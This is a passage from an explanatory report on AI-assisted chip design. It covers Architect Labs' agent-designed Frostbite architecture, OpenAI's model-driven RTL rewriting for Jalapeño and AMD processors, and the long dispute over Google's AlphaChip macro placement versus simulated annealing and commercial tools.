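*Ablation* tests can identify useless features. Designers remove one feature from the finished design, run the programs again and measure how much performance is lost. The company's timeline of the project ends with ablations, but neither TechSpot nor Faisal gives any results from them. The results matter to the company's case because they could show how much of the gain comes from the new architecture and how much from ordinary tuning that would also have helped a conventional core.

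In layout, the last step, the clock rate fell well below the synthesis estimate. A model that counts only clock cycles can't predict this loss. Architect Labs reports that its agents iterated through to the GDS file, so they could have used layout results to revise the architecture. But layout is slow, so the agents probably had to judge most of the 58 ideas on the faster cycle-count model alone.

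### What the agents started with

Architect Labs says Frostbite was designed with "zero architectural priors". A prior is an assumption made before the search begins. The claim is plausible if it means only that the agents had no existing processor design to modify, as TechSpot describes, but people supplied much else.

| Part of the project | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Set the aim and chose the 25 programs | |
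| Computing model | Published interaction nets in 1990 and created Vine | Chose interaction nets, according to TechSpot |
| Specification | Built ASL and deleted the first proposal | Wrote the 141-page proposal |
| Design | Built the agent system | Proposed changes and produced the instruction set, microarchitecture and RTL |
| Checking and layout | Provided design tools and data for a 7-nanometre process | Verified the RTL and produced the GDS file |

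The choice of test programs favours certain architectures. Of the 25 programs, 18 belong to the groups for independent pieces, parallel rounds and recursion, where a processor can usually do much of the work in parallel. The company also shrank some of the programs, which suits small local memories. Both choices favour a grid of small tiles, which is the design the search produced. Testing on large databases and compilers might have led to a different design.

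The agents also had prior knowledge of their own. Language models learn from text that includes decades of writing about processors, and these agents looked through research papers before they started designing. Interaction nets, work stealing and grids of tiles were all in the published literature. The company's word "discovered" therefore fits the selection and combination of known ideas better than the invention of a new principle. Human architects mostly work this way too. The Reduceron's designers, for example, didn't invent graph reduction.

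It is harder to tell how freely the agents chose interaction nets. The company presents the choice as a result of the agents' exploration, but Vine already existed and nets were a known candidate for new hardware. A team member could have steered the agents towards nets with a prompt or a reading list without considering that an architectural decision. There is no evidence that anyone did, and the agents' logs from the exploration stage could settle the question.

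The checklist in *Design Loops, Design Spaces, and Architectural Claims* for claims about new architectures includes the rule for rejecting a candidate and who owns the decision. Knowing both for the 21 ideas that Frostbite's developers dropped would show whether people or agents decided what was good enough.

Repeating the project would be a stronger test. The company could give fresh agents the same programs and tools, without mentioning nets, and see what they design. If most runs produced a design about as efficient as Frostbite, with or without nets, Frostbite's success could be credited to the method. If only one run in twenty did, its success would be due more to luck or human guidance.

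### Would other chips follow?

The prediction about every class of chip depends on how much the agents may change in each class. *What the Architect Owns* describes the human architect's job as deciding which contracts are fixed and which an automated tool may change. A contract is something that other parts of a system rely on, such as an instruction set. Frostbite's agents had so much freedom because the company gave up compatibility with existing software.

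AI accelerators offer similar freedom. A fairly small number of kernels do most of the computation in an AI model, and agents can rewrite them whenever the hardware changes, as Redwood's did. Network switches offer less freedom because they have to exchange data with other manufacturers' equipment according to published standards. Agents could redesign the inside of a switch chip but not how it communicates over the cable. Server processors fall in between, since some customers can recompile their programs and others can't.

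Frostbite is so far the company's only published example of an architecture that agents chose, since Redwood's came from people. One success doesn't show how often the method works, especially when the company decides which projects to publish. A second agent-chosen architecture, for a different kind of chip, would be much better evidence. The next Redwood could provide that, and Qwen, running on the current Redwood, has already helped with its design. But if two people write the specification again, the chip will mainly be another test of how well agents carry out a human plan.

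## The case for AI that improves human-led chip designs

OpenAI's models do a narrower job than Frostbite's agents. They rewrite individual circuits inside chips whose architecture people have already chosen, and some of those circuits now work in silicon. OpenAI described the work in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* on 18 November 2026, the same day Architect Labs announced Frostbite.

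The argument for this approach is that engineers can check every change. The existing circuit already works, so software can test whether a rewritten version behaves the same way. The company would otherwise have manufactured the existing circuit, so any saving over it is money the company would have spent. A new architecture such as Frostbite lacks both advantages, because the agents had no older circuit to match and the size of the reported gain depends on which conventional core the company chose for comparison.

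### The rewriting loop

Engineers usually write RTL in a language such as SystemVerilog. A rewriting system works on one block of this code at a time:

1. The model reads the block's code, often with measurements of its area, delay and power.
2. It proposes a rewrite.
3. Software checks that the new version behaves like the old one, and rejects it if not.
4. Synthesis software turns the new version into gates and estimates its PPA.
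5. The system keeps the new version if it beats the best one so far, and the model sees the results before it tries again.

*Alpha-RTL* (2026) includes the prompts for one such system. The first prompt contains a working design, its area, delay and power, and a request for a correct design with a lower product of the three. Later prompts add the previous attempt and how much it changed the product. Scoring by the product lets the model trade one quantity for another. If a rewrite takes up 10% less area but draws 4% more power at the same speed, its product is 0.90 × 1.04 = 0.936 times the old one, which counts as a 6.4% improvement.

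A bad suggestion wastes only computer time. In *RTLREX* (2026), a rewrite replaces the current version only if it passes the validity and equivalence checks and has a lower complexity score. A run that hits its time limit still returns the best version that passed. RTLREX scores the complexity of the code because its purpose is to recover high-level RTL for an existing circuit. Shorter code doesn't always produce a smaller circuit, so a system meant to improve a chip has to measure the gates.

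Rewording the code can improve a chip even though synthesis software already optimises the circuit. *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026) explains that two descriptions with the same function can give the software different opportunities to optimise. Older rewriting tools apply a fixed list of substitutions, whereas a language model can propose a change that isn't on any list.

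雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's work, gives the example of a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products. The simplest version adds the products one after another, in a chain of 15 additions. A tree also uses 15 additions, but it adds eight pairs of products at once, then four, then two, then one, so a signal passes through only four additions.

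Synthesis software can often find the tree by itself. It has less freedom with the pipeline registers, which hold values from one clock cycle to the next. If the calculation takes two cycles, a register has to divide it somewhere, and the number of bits it must hold depends on the place:

| Position of the register | Values held | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| After the multipliers | 16 of 16 bits | 256 |
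| After the first level of additions | 8 of 17 bits | 136 |
| After the second level | 4 of 18 bits | 72 |
| After the third level | 2 of 19 bits | 38 |

Moving the register from the first position to the third saves 184 bits of storage. But two more levels of addition then have to fit in the first clock cycle, which may force a slower clock. The best position depends on the clock target and the manufacturing process, so the model has to try several positions and measure the results.

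Other rewrites save power without changing the arithmetic. A register uses energy each time the clock ticks, even if its value stays the same, and *clock gating* switches the clock off for registers that have nothing new to store. In *AUTOGATE* (2026), each module of a design has its own agent, which looks for registers that are often idle and rewrites the code so that synthesis software will gate them. The gating circuits use area and power, so the agents try fine, medium and coarse groupings of registers. Another agent works out why each attempt helped or hurt and records the lesson for the rest.

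AUTOGATE synthesises only the module that an agent has changed, which is much faster than rebuilding the whole design. This works for clock gating because whether a register is idle depends mostly on logic in the same module. It would work less well for something like Frostbite's work stealing, where a change to one tile affects how busy its neighbours are.

### Checking that nothing else changed

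Equivalence checkers use mathematical proof to check whether two circuits agree on every possible input. Running test inputs can't establish this, because a circuit with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years.

Proving that the revised circuit is equivalent to the original is fairly simple if the registers stay where they were, because the checker can compare the logic between them piece by piece. When a model moves a register or stores intermediate results in a different form, the two circuits no longer match internally. The checker must then start both from reset and show that they respond correctly to every permitted sequence of inputs. Engineers call this *sequential equivalence checking*. There can be so many possible states that the checker never finishes.

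雷峰网 describes an error that ordinary tests could easily miss. A model might remove a register from a pipeline, leaving a circuit that still gives correct results as long as data flows steadily. But if the next circuit pauses while new data is still arriving, the new data may overwrite the waiting result that the register used to hold.

Such timing problems have been a weak point for language models. *Rethinking LLM-Based RTL Code Optimization Via Timing Logic Metamorphosis* (2025) found that they could optimise complex logic and data paths effectively but needed improvement on timing logic. The models in use by late 2026 are much stronger, and 雷峰网 reports that those used in the work with AMD rewrote control and data-movement circuits as well as arithmetic. OpenAI says it used Synopsys tools to check that each change preserved the block's behaviour, but hasn't said which kinds of equivalence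 check it ran.

The old circuit makes a good reference because engineers have spent years testing it. It is also independent of the model, unlike the test environments that Redwood's AI system wrote for its own design. However, a model that rewrites the circuit will reproduce any bug in the original.

### OpenAI's own chip

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first custom chip, developed with Broadcom to run trained AI models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) mentioned that AI had helped optimise the arithmetic circuits, which let the team fit more computing power into the chip on schedule. The November post gave details.

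The work began in early 2025. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026) identifies the model used as GPT-4o, while 雷峰网 identifies it as o3-mini. Both are far weaker than the models of late 2026. An early model could still be useful because the checks rejected its bad rewrites, so it needed to produce only one good rewrite among many.

The models rearranged pipelines, let different operations share hardware, and reduced the amount of data stored between stages. One multiplier now finishes in one clock cycle instead of two, and its cell area (the total area of its gates) shrank by about 15%. An adder also shrank by about 15% but still takes two cycles. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced cell area by about 13% in the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and by about 10% in the matrix unit.

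The multiplier is the most striking of these results, since designers usually have to accept a larger circuit to get a faster one. Removing a pipeline stage also removes its registers, which may explain part of the reduction in area. But the new multiplier isn't equivalent to the old one cycle by cycle, because it produces its result earlier. The surrounding circuits must handle this change in timing, so verification has to cover the multiplier's interface with them as well as its arithmetic.

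凤凰网 reports that OpenAI confirmed the improvements while bringing up the first chips. This is stronger evidence than any available for Frostbite or Redwood, neither of which has been manufactured. It shows that the rewritten circuits work, but not how much area they saved, because no Jalapeño was manufactured with the old circuits for comparison. The 13% and 10% figures are still estimates from design software.

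OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the method on the company's podcast. According to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, the team takes components that people have already optimised and "just pour[s] compute into it". Brockman said the models found improvements that would have taken human designers weeks. On that account, the main benefit is that engineers get further before the deadline, even if people could have found the same changes themselves.

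### AMD's processors

The blocks that OpenAI's models improved for AMD were a harder test than Jalapeño. Jalapeño was a first-generation design, so its circuits may have had a fair amount of room for improvement. AMD's engineers had refined their flagship GPU over many years, and even a 1% or 2% gain can be hard to achieve on such mature circuits.

OpenAI reports PPA improvements of up to 14% on important GPU blocks. AMD has put some of the changes into a design that it recently sent for manufacture, and others into the production files for later versions. It has also verified single-digit percentage gains on important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

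AMD's decision to manufacture the circuits is good evidence that they are correct. A failed tape-out could have delayed the product by months, so AMD had a strong reason to check the changes thoroughly. The decision is weaker evidence of how large the gains are, and measurements from the finished chips are not yet public.

The 14% is also hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't published separate figures for power, speed and area. If OpenAI scored designs by multiplying the three together, as Alpha-RTL does, improving each by 5% would give 0.95³ = 0.857, or a 14% improvement overall. A block with 14% less area and no other change would get nearly the same score. Since 14% is the upper end of the range, the typical block gained less.

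OpenAI says less than five months of work achieved what would normally take about a year. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, treats this time saving as alleged. Unless a second team worked on the same blocks without the models, the comparison is based on AMD's past rate of progress or its engineers' judgement. Progress on a mature design also tends to slow, so a fast first pass doesn't mean the next five months will bring another 14%.

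### Models that run the design tools

OpenAI and Synopsys are developing a specialised model, GPT-Synopsys. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reports that the model will operate chip-design software itself, so that engineers can deliver more sophisticated chips faster. OpenAI's current models already use Synopsys tools to test their rewrites. GPT-Synopsys should also be able to interpret the tools' reports on missed timing targets, failed checks and area, and decide what to change.

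Predicting which rewrites will fail could matter most in layout, where each test is slow. If a model produces 50 rewrites that look good after synthesis, and each takes ten hours to lay out, testing them all takes 500 hours of computing. A model that could predict from the earlier reports that 40 of them would fail would reduce this to 100 hours.

Layout can also erase a gain seen at synthesis. If a model merges two adders that are never needed at the same time, the gate count falls. But data may then have to travel from distant parts of the chip to the shared adder, and the longer wires and extra switches can outweigh the benefit of removing the second adder. Frostbite lost more than a third of its clock rate between synthesis and layout, and a rewritten block can lose its advantage in the same way.

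### Google and Nvidia

Google DeepMind had reported a small example of this approach in May 2025. Its AlphaEvolve system uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically, and builds on the best of them. The team applied it to an arithmetic circuit in the matrix unit of Google's TPU, an AI accelerator. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from the already highly optimised code. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip.

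However, the AlphaEvolve team noted that synthesis software had independently found the same saving. The rewrite made the source code cleaner, but it may not have made the finished chip smaller. Showing that a model has contributed something requires running both the original and rewritten designs through the full set of optimisation tools and comparing the results.

Nvidia's work on adders passes this test. Its PrefixRL system used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to arrange the internal structure of adders and similar circuits. In 2022 the company reported that its best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than one of the same speed produced by a leading commercial tool. The Hopper GPU architecture contained nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed this way. Engineers had already decided that the chip needed adders, where to put them, and how fast they had to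 be.

According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, dreams of asking an AI model for a new GPU and going skiing for a couple of days while it does the work. For now, Nvidia's models design individual circuits, verify designs and test layouts.

### From one block to the whole chip

Shrinking one block reduces the whole chip's area by a smaller percentage. If a block fills a share *f* of the chip and its area falls by a share *s*, the chip's area falls by *f* × *s*. For example, shrinking a unit that fills 10% of the chip by 13% reduces the chip's area by 1.3%. If a matrix unit fills another 30% and shrinks by 10%, the chip's area falls by another 3%, for a total of 4.3%. The 10% and 30% shares are only examples, since OpenAI hasn't said how much of Jalapeño each unit fills.

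The saving may be smaller still, because OpenAI's percentages apply to gates and a unit can also contain memory. If gates make up half of the vector unit's area, a 13% cut in gate area shrinks the unit by 6.5% and the chip by 0.65%.

Small reductions in chip area can still be worth a lot. A company that spends $1 billion a year manufacturing one chip would save roughly $13 million by making it 1.3% smaller. Designers can instead use the freed space for more hardware. If every matrix unit shrinks by 10%, the same area holds about 11% more of them. How much faster the chip then runs depends on the task. Extra units help when an AI model processes a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. When the model generates text one piece at a time, memory speed is usually the limit, so the extra units would often sit idle.

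The same calculation limits how much improving a single block can help. If a block uses 30% of a chip's power, eliminating all of that power would raise performance per watt by a factor of only 1 / 0.7 = 1.43. Reaching 4.59 through energy savings alone would require cutting the energy for each task by 78%, which is impossible by improving one block unless that block uses at least 78% of the chip's power.

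### What rewriting leaves in place

The loop uses *local search*, repeatedly changing an existing design and keeping the improvements. It can shrink a multiplier, but it can't find a better set of units for the chip. This is why Architect Labs wants to restart the design process from first principles.

Local search misses such designs partly because it rejects any step that makes things worse. In the earlier compiler and core example, changing only the compiler halved efficiency, so a strict loop would never have gone on to change both. Developers can loosen this rule fairly easily. AlphaEvolve, for example, keeps a varied collection of programs, including some that aren't the current best, and may later build on those.

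The rule that behaviour must stay the same is harder to give up because it makes rewriting safe, though it also keeps the result close to the original design. A model that may change how a block communicates, or which instructions the processor supports, has more designs to choose from. But the old circuit can then no longer serve as the reference, so someone has to write and check a new specification.

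In OpenAI's tests on two small open-source RISC-V cores, its models scored higher when they designed a core from a written specification than when they improved the existing RTL. 雷峰网 attributes the difference to the constraints of the old design. The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because a model working from the specification could leave out features that the original core had.

*LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* notes that earlier systems changed either the RTL or the synthesis software, but not both. Its method can change both, with the choice made separately for each region of a circuit. This could produce savings that neither kind of change would achieve alone. The architecture would stay the same, so the finished processor would still run the same instructions on the same main blocks.

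The two approaches overlap. OpenAI's models changed the microarchitecture inside a block whenever they moved a pipeline stage. After settling on a concept, Frostbite's agents spent much of their effort testing changes and keeping the ones that helped. To compare the approaches directly, researchers could give agents the same tools and computing budget to tune a conventional core for the programs used in Frostbite's search, then run both designs on the held-out programs. If the tuned core came close to Frostbite, most of the reported gain would be available without a new instruction set.

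## The sceptical case and the dispute over AI floorplanning

Sceptics want that kind of comparison, open data and replication by another team before they accept any gain from AI chip design. Their main example is AlphaChip, Google's system for placing the large parts of a chip. Researchers have argued since 2021 about whether it outperforms an algorithm from the 1980s.

### How AlphaChip works

Engineers divide a chip such as Google's TPU into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. A block can contain a few hundred *macros*, which are large fixed components such as memories, and millions of *standard cells*, which are small logic gates. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that positions the macros. Older software can place the standard cells well once the macros are in position, but human experts used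 to spend months placing the macros.

The system starts from the *netlist*, which lists the components and the wires between them, and treats it as a graph. Software first groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters to keep the graph small. It then connects any two nodes that exchange signals. The connection has a weight of 1 if the signal passes through no registers, and the weight halves with each register it passes through. Nodes more than four registers apart get no connection.

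A *graph neural network* turns this graph into numbers that the rest of the system can use. Each node starts with numbers describing its type, size, position and connections. The network computes numbers for each connection from the two nodes it joins, updates each node from the average of its connections, and repeats both steps. After a few rounds, the numbers for a macro also reflect its neighbours and their neighbours. The team trained this network by having it predict the scores of 10,000 placements.

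The system then places the macros one at a time:

1. It divides the block into a grid, typically about 30 by 30 cells and never more than 128 by 128.
2. It takes the largest macro that it hasn't placed yet.
3. It rules out the grid cells where the macro would overlap another or make an area too crowded.
4. A second neural network gives each remaining cell a probability, and the system picks a cell at random according to those probabilities.
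5. After the last macro, a *force-directed* method places the clusters of standard cells. It treats wires as springs that pull connected parts together, and pushes overlapping parts away from each other.
6. The system scores the layout, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

AlphaChip receives a score only at the end of a layout, so for a block with 133 macros, it has to learn about 133 choices from one number. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) attributes AlphaChip's low sample efficiency, its need for a great many practice layouts, to this late scoring.

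### Scoring a layout

Training needs tens of thousands of scored layouts, far more than commercial tools could evaluate, so AlphaChip uses a quick substitute for their measurements:

R = −(wirelength) − λ · (congestion) − γ · (density)

R is the reward, and the Nature paper sets both λ and γ to 0.01. The software estimates congestion by working out roughly how much wiring crosses each grid cell and averaging the most crowded tenth of the cells. Density measures how tightly the components are packed. In the 2020 preprint, Mirhoseini and colleagues used density only as a limit, not as part of the reward.

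Wirelength is the sum of an estimate for each *net*, a group of pins that must be wired together. The usual estimate is *half-perimeter wirelength*, which is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains all the pins:

HPWL = (max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*)

For pins at (1,1), (4,3) and (2,5), *x* runs from 1 to 4 and *y* from 1 to 5, so the half-perimeter wirelength is 3 + 4 = 7. Real wires can match this estimate if they run horizontally and vertically and meet at (2,3), which gives three pieces with lengths of 3, 2 and 2. Nets with many pins often need more wire than this estimate, so Google's version multiplies it by a factor that grows with the size of the net. Its published formula also adds 1 to both the width and height of the rectangle around the pins, giving 9 in this example. That adds the same amount to every layout of a given block, so it doesn't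 change which layout has the least wire.

The estimate is very fast to compute, but it does not account for timing. A chip's clock rate depends on its slowest signal paths, and a layout can have short wires on average while one critical wire is far too long.

### What Google reported

The team pre-trained the system on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then trained it further on each of five new blocks for up to six hours. The team reported that the resulting layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

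To compare the layouts, the team fixed the macros and had a commercial tool place the standard cells. The AI layouts had a smaller worst timing violation, which is how late the slowest signal arrives, than the human layouts for all five blocks. They used less power for three blocks, by up to 12%, and had shorter wires for three, but their total timing violation, which adds up how late all the late signals are, was larger for three. Google also tested RePlAce, an academic placement program, and judged its layouts for three blocks unusable.

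Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report 10 AlphaChip layouts in Google's TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation, which went to manufacture in October 2022. Google's Axion server processor has another seven. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the layouts have improved with each TPU generation. MediaTek, a chip company that also works with Google on TPUs, announced in 2024 that it had extended AlphaChip for its own designs.

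### The critics' case

Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) collects the main criticisms. One is that the six-hour figure leaves out the 48 hours of pre-training. How much this matters depends on how often Google reuses the pre-trained system. Spread over five blocks, pre-training adds 9.6 hours to each, but over a hundred blocks it adds less than half an hour. The six hours also cover only the macros, whereas RePlAce and commercial tools place the standard cells as well.

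Markov also considers the baselines weak. The paper doesn't report how experienced the human designers were or how hard they tried. RePlAce is meant to move millions of separate components at once, but Google ran it on the clustered netlist, which removes much of its advantage.

The criticism of the third baseline, *simulated annealing*, led to the most testing. This method from the early 1980s starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that improves the score and sometimes one that worsens it, which helps it escape from layouts that no single change can improve. The usual rule accepts a change that worsens the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that falls during the run. For example, the method accepts a worsening of 0.005 about 37% of the time when *T* is 0.005, but less than 1% of the time once *T*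 has fallen to 0.001.

A second team at Google gave simulated annealing more kinds of move and better starting layouts. In a 2022 manuscript, the team reported that this improved version usually beat the reinforcement-learning system on the same scoring measure, in less time. Google declined to publish the manuscript. Goldie and colleagues say that an internal committee found that the experiments didn't support the manuscript's conclusions, and that they got much better results from AlphaChip than the manuscript reported.

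Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher who had worked on the manuscript, and he sued for wrongful termination, alleging fraud in the original research. The team behind that research denies this and cites a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee had said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, ran a comparison that outsiders could check far more fully than the previous one. They used the code Google had released in 2022 and rebuilt two parts that were available only in compiled form. They compared the methods on three open-source processor designs, each in a 45-nanometre and a 12-nanometre process. A commercial placer from Cadence did best overall, followed by simulated annealing and then Google's system.

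The San Diego team also discovered that Google had used rough starting positions from a commercial Synopsys tool when grouping the standard cells. The Nature paper hadn't mentioned this step, which improved key results by 7–10% in the 2023 tests. But Goldie and colleagues found no loss of quality without it on a newer TPU block, and the San Diego team found little difference when it repeated its test with updated software. The omission made the paper harder to reproduce, but the step probably doesn't explain AlphaChip's results.

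### Google's reply

Goldie and colleagues objected that the San Diego team hadn't run their method as described. Their main complaint was that the team had skipped pre-training, even though AlphaChip is supposed to improve with experience. They compared this to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing system, by a version that had never seen a game. In their own test on Ariane, a small open-source processor, a system without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained one achieved in six.

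The San Diego team had a reasonable excuse for not pre-training. Google didn't release a pre-trained model until August 2024, and it had said in its instructions that training from scratch gave results as good as the paper's or better. But neither fact shows how a pre-trained system would have performed.

The other objections concerned computing power, training time and the test circuits. The 2023 study used 26 programs to generate practice layouts and half as many GPUs as Google, which had used 512 such programs. Published training curves for four of the six test cases suggested that the team had stopped training too early. The test circuits used 45- and 12-nanometre processes, which were much older than those used for TPUs. In newer processes, wiring becomes congested at lower densities, so the reward may need different weights.

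Google had also compared AlphaChip with commercial tools in May 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. The test was well designed because the engineers didn't know which method had produced each layout. But software licences prevented Google from publishing the details, so outsiders can't check whether the commercial tools had suitable settings.

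### The second San Diego study

The San Diego team then repeated its work with most of these objections in mind. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025, used this set-up:

| | Google, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model, trained on 20 TPU blocks |
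| Programs generating layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training on the test design | Up to 6 hours | 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds |
| Manufacturing process | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The team still used less hardware than Google, but it let the system run for much more than six hours. The team cited a 2022 paper by Google researchers to argue that using less hardware would slow training without making the final layouts worse.

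The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in the academic 7-nanometre process ASAP7 were:

| Method | Wire length | Total timing violation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip with Google's pre-training | 8.88 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.27 m | 425 ns | 10 hours |
| RePlAce | 6.72 m | 590 ns | 12 minutes |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 6.10 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes |
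| Human experts | 6.52 m | 357 ns | Under 12 hours |

AlphaChip's results on BlackParrot were among its worse ones. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine combinations of design and process, but AlphaChip had the smaller total timing violation in most of the nine. Cadence's placer produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in all nine.

AlphaChip also needed far more computing than simulated annealing or Cadence's placer. For BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process, Cheng and colleagues counted each GPU as ten processors and calculated that AlphaChip used (8 × 10 + 256) × 64 hours, or about 21,500 processor-hours. Simulated annealing used 896, and Cadence's placer used fewer than three.

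Goldie and colleagues had suggested that newer commercial tools might have benefited from their published work, so the San Diego team tested Cadence's placer from software versions 19.1, 20.1 and 21.1 on the 7-nanometre Ariane. Version 19.1, released before Google's paper, produced 13% less wiring than AlphaChip, although AlphaChip's total timing violation was smaller.

One could still suspect that the San Diego team had run AlphaChip badly. The best evidence against this comes from the only test design that Google itself has published, a 7-nanometre version of Ariane. The released code reverses the sign of the reward and calls it a cost, so lower is better, and this test weighted congestion and density at 0.5 each. Google's best published run had a cost of 0.787. The San Diego team's run with the pre-trained model did better:

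0.092 + 0.5 × 0.829 + 0.5 × 0.509 = 0.761

Simulated annealing reached a cost of 0.750, which is only slightly better, but it had 14% less estimated wiring. Wirelength makes up only about an eighth of the cost, so this difference hardly affects the total.

Pre-training did help on a harder problem. The team joined four copies of this design into one with 532 macros. AlphaChip failed to learn a usable layout from scratch, but succeeded after 189 hours when it started from Google's pre-trained model. Simulated annealing took 10 hours and produced a layout with 12% less estimated wiring.

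### The score and the finished chip

A quick score is useful only if layouts that score well also turn out well after routing. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane. They used a rank correlation, which measures how often, across all pairs of layouts, the one with the better score also has the better final result. A value of 1 means always, and 0 means half the time.

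The score's correlation with wire length was 0.40, so the better layout had the better score in about 70% of pairs. For the worst timing violation, the correlation was 0.05, or about 53% of pairs, which is barely better than chance. Goldie and colleagues reply that machine learning often works with weak proxies, and that the team's similar test in 2023 had excluded poorly scoring layouts. The later test also excluded them. Including bad layouts would probably raise the correlation, but designers mostly have to choose among good ones.

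Chance also affects the timing results. In nine runs of AlphaChip from scratch on the same design, the total timing violation ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Three of those runs used the same random seed, which is supposed to make a program's results identical each time, but still ranged from 164 to 355. The main comparison in the Nature paper gives one figure per block and method, so some of AlphaChip's timing advantage could be luck.

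The San Diego study tested the method in the Nature paper rather than the newest version. In *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Songhori and colleagues (2021) had already replaced the force-directed step with DREAMPlace, a more modern placement program. Google's team now recommends this version. The San Diego team left this version out of the main comparison because it wanted to judge the original claims, so Google's current system may be better than these results suggest.

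### How Nature handled the paper

According to Markov, Nature's editors had accepted the paper on condition that the authors release their code and data. The code came out seven months after publication, but the TPU blocks remained private. In September 2023, Nature said in an added note that the paper's performance claims were in question and that it was investigating. That month, Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego team, retracted the favourable commentary he had originally published in the journal, as Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* also recounts.

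The investigation ended in the authors' favour in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor's message telling them there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September, the journal removed its note and published an addendum that introduced the name AlphaChip, disclosed the use of starting positions and gave the size of the blocks in the study. The original paper had mentioned "up to a few hundred" macros per block, but *AlphaChip (controversy)*, a reference article on the dispute, reports that the largest test block had 131.

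Markov replied that the addendum dealt with none of the major concerns. Goldie and colleagues point out that he had co-authored the unpublished Google manuscript on which his own article relied, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They say he disclosed neither fact. The Association for Computing Machinery, which published the article, has since attached an expression of concern to it and is investigating.

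Other people in the dispute also have interests. Kahng helped create RePlAce, one of the programs that Google said it had beaten, while Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive, a company that uses AI to design chips. Experiments that others can rerun are therefore especially valuable.

In late 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published case of an outside team reproducing the Nature results. Thomas Andersen, who leads AI work at Synopsys, said in 2026 that attempts to improve core chip-design algorithms with reinforcement learning had not really worked. Some researchers are still trying. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* favours learning the reward from human experts' layouts, because a simple formula leaves out much of what makes a placement good.

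The evidence supports a narrower claim than Google's original one. AlphaChip can produce layouts good enough for a major company's chips, and Google's growing use of it suggests that its engineers find it helpful. Markov suggests that Google may be using an inferior method simply because Google developed it. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because TPUs are a multibillion-dollar project and the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts. But engineers could reasonably prefer AlphaChip to manual work without having tried the best alternative. On public designs, AlphaChip hasn't shown a consistent advantage over simulated annealing or commercial software.

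### Questions for other AI-designed chips

The dispute shows how much a result can depend on who tunes the baseline. Between its two studies, the San Diego team improved its own version of simulated annealing. The new version ran 80 copies at once and periodically replaced the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. This improved the score by up to 26% in the same running time, with a quarter of the processors. If experts who already wanted simulated annealing to do well could find that much improvement, a team promoting a rival method could easily have missed it. Developers of an AI-designed chip therefore need to say which baseline they used, who tuned it and how much effort they spent, but Frostbite's reference core has not been publicly named.

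Google's code is mostly public, but nobody outside the company can rerun the original TPU comparisons because the chip designs are secret. Goldie and colleagues had a similar complaint about the 2023 San Diego study. Its 12-nanometre designs were proprietary, and they say the team didn't share the 45-nanometre netlists despite more than ten requests. The San Diego team published the data and scripts for its later study, and a reviewer and other researchers independently reproduced its simulated-annealing results.

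Before Google released its code, another team at the company reproduced the Nature results, first with the original program and then with one it wrote itself. This makes a simple programming error less likely. But the team used the same private blocks, so its work couldn't show whether the method would do as well on other companies' chips or against a stronger baseline.

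## What the 4.59-fold efficiency figure measures

The 4.59-fold figure is the ratio of Frostbite's efficiency to that of a reference core, so it could be high because Frostbite is efficient or because the reference core is inefficient. AlphaChip's developers and critics had a similar disagreement about baselines. Frostbite's published results allow some checks on how much the choice of programs, the reference core and the estimates contributed to the figure.

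### The 25 programs

The table lists the programs that Architect Labs chose, with an asterisk beside the five that it added later.

| Group | Used for tuning | Held out |
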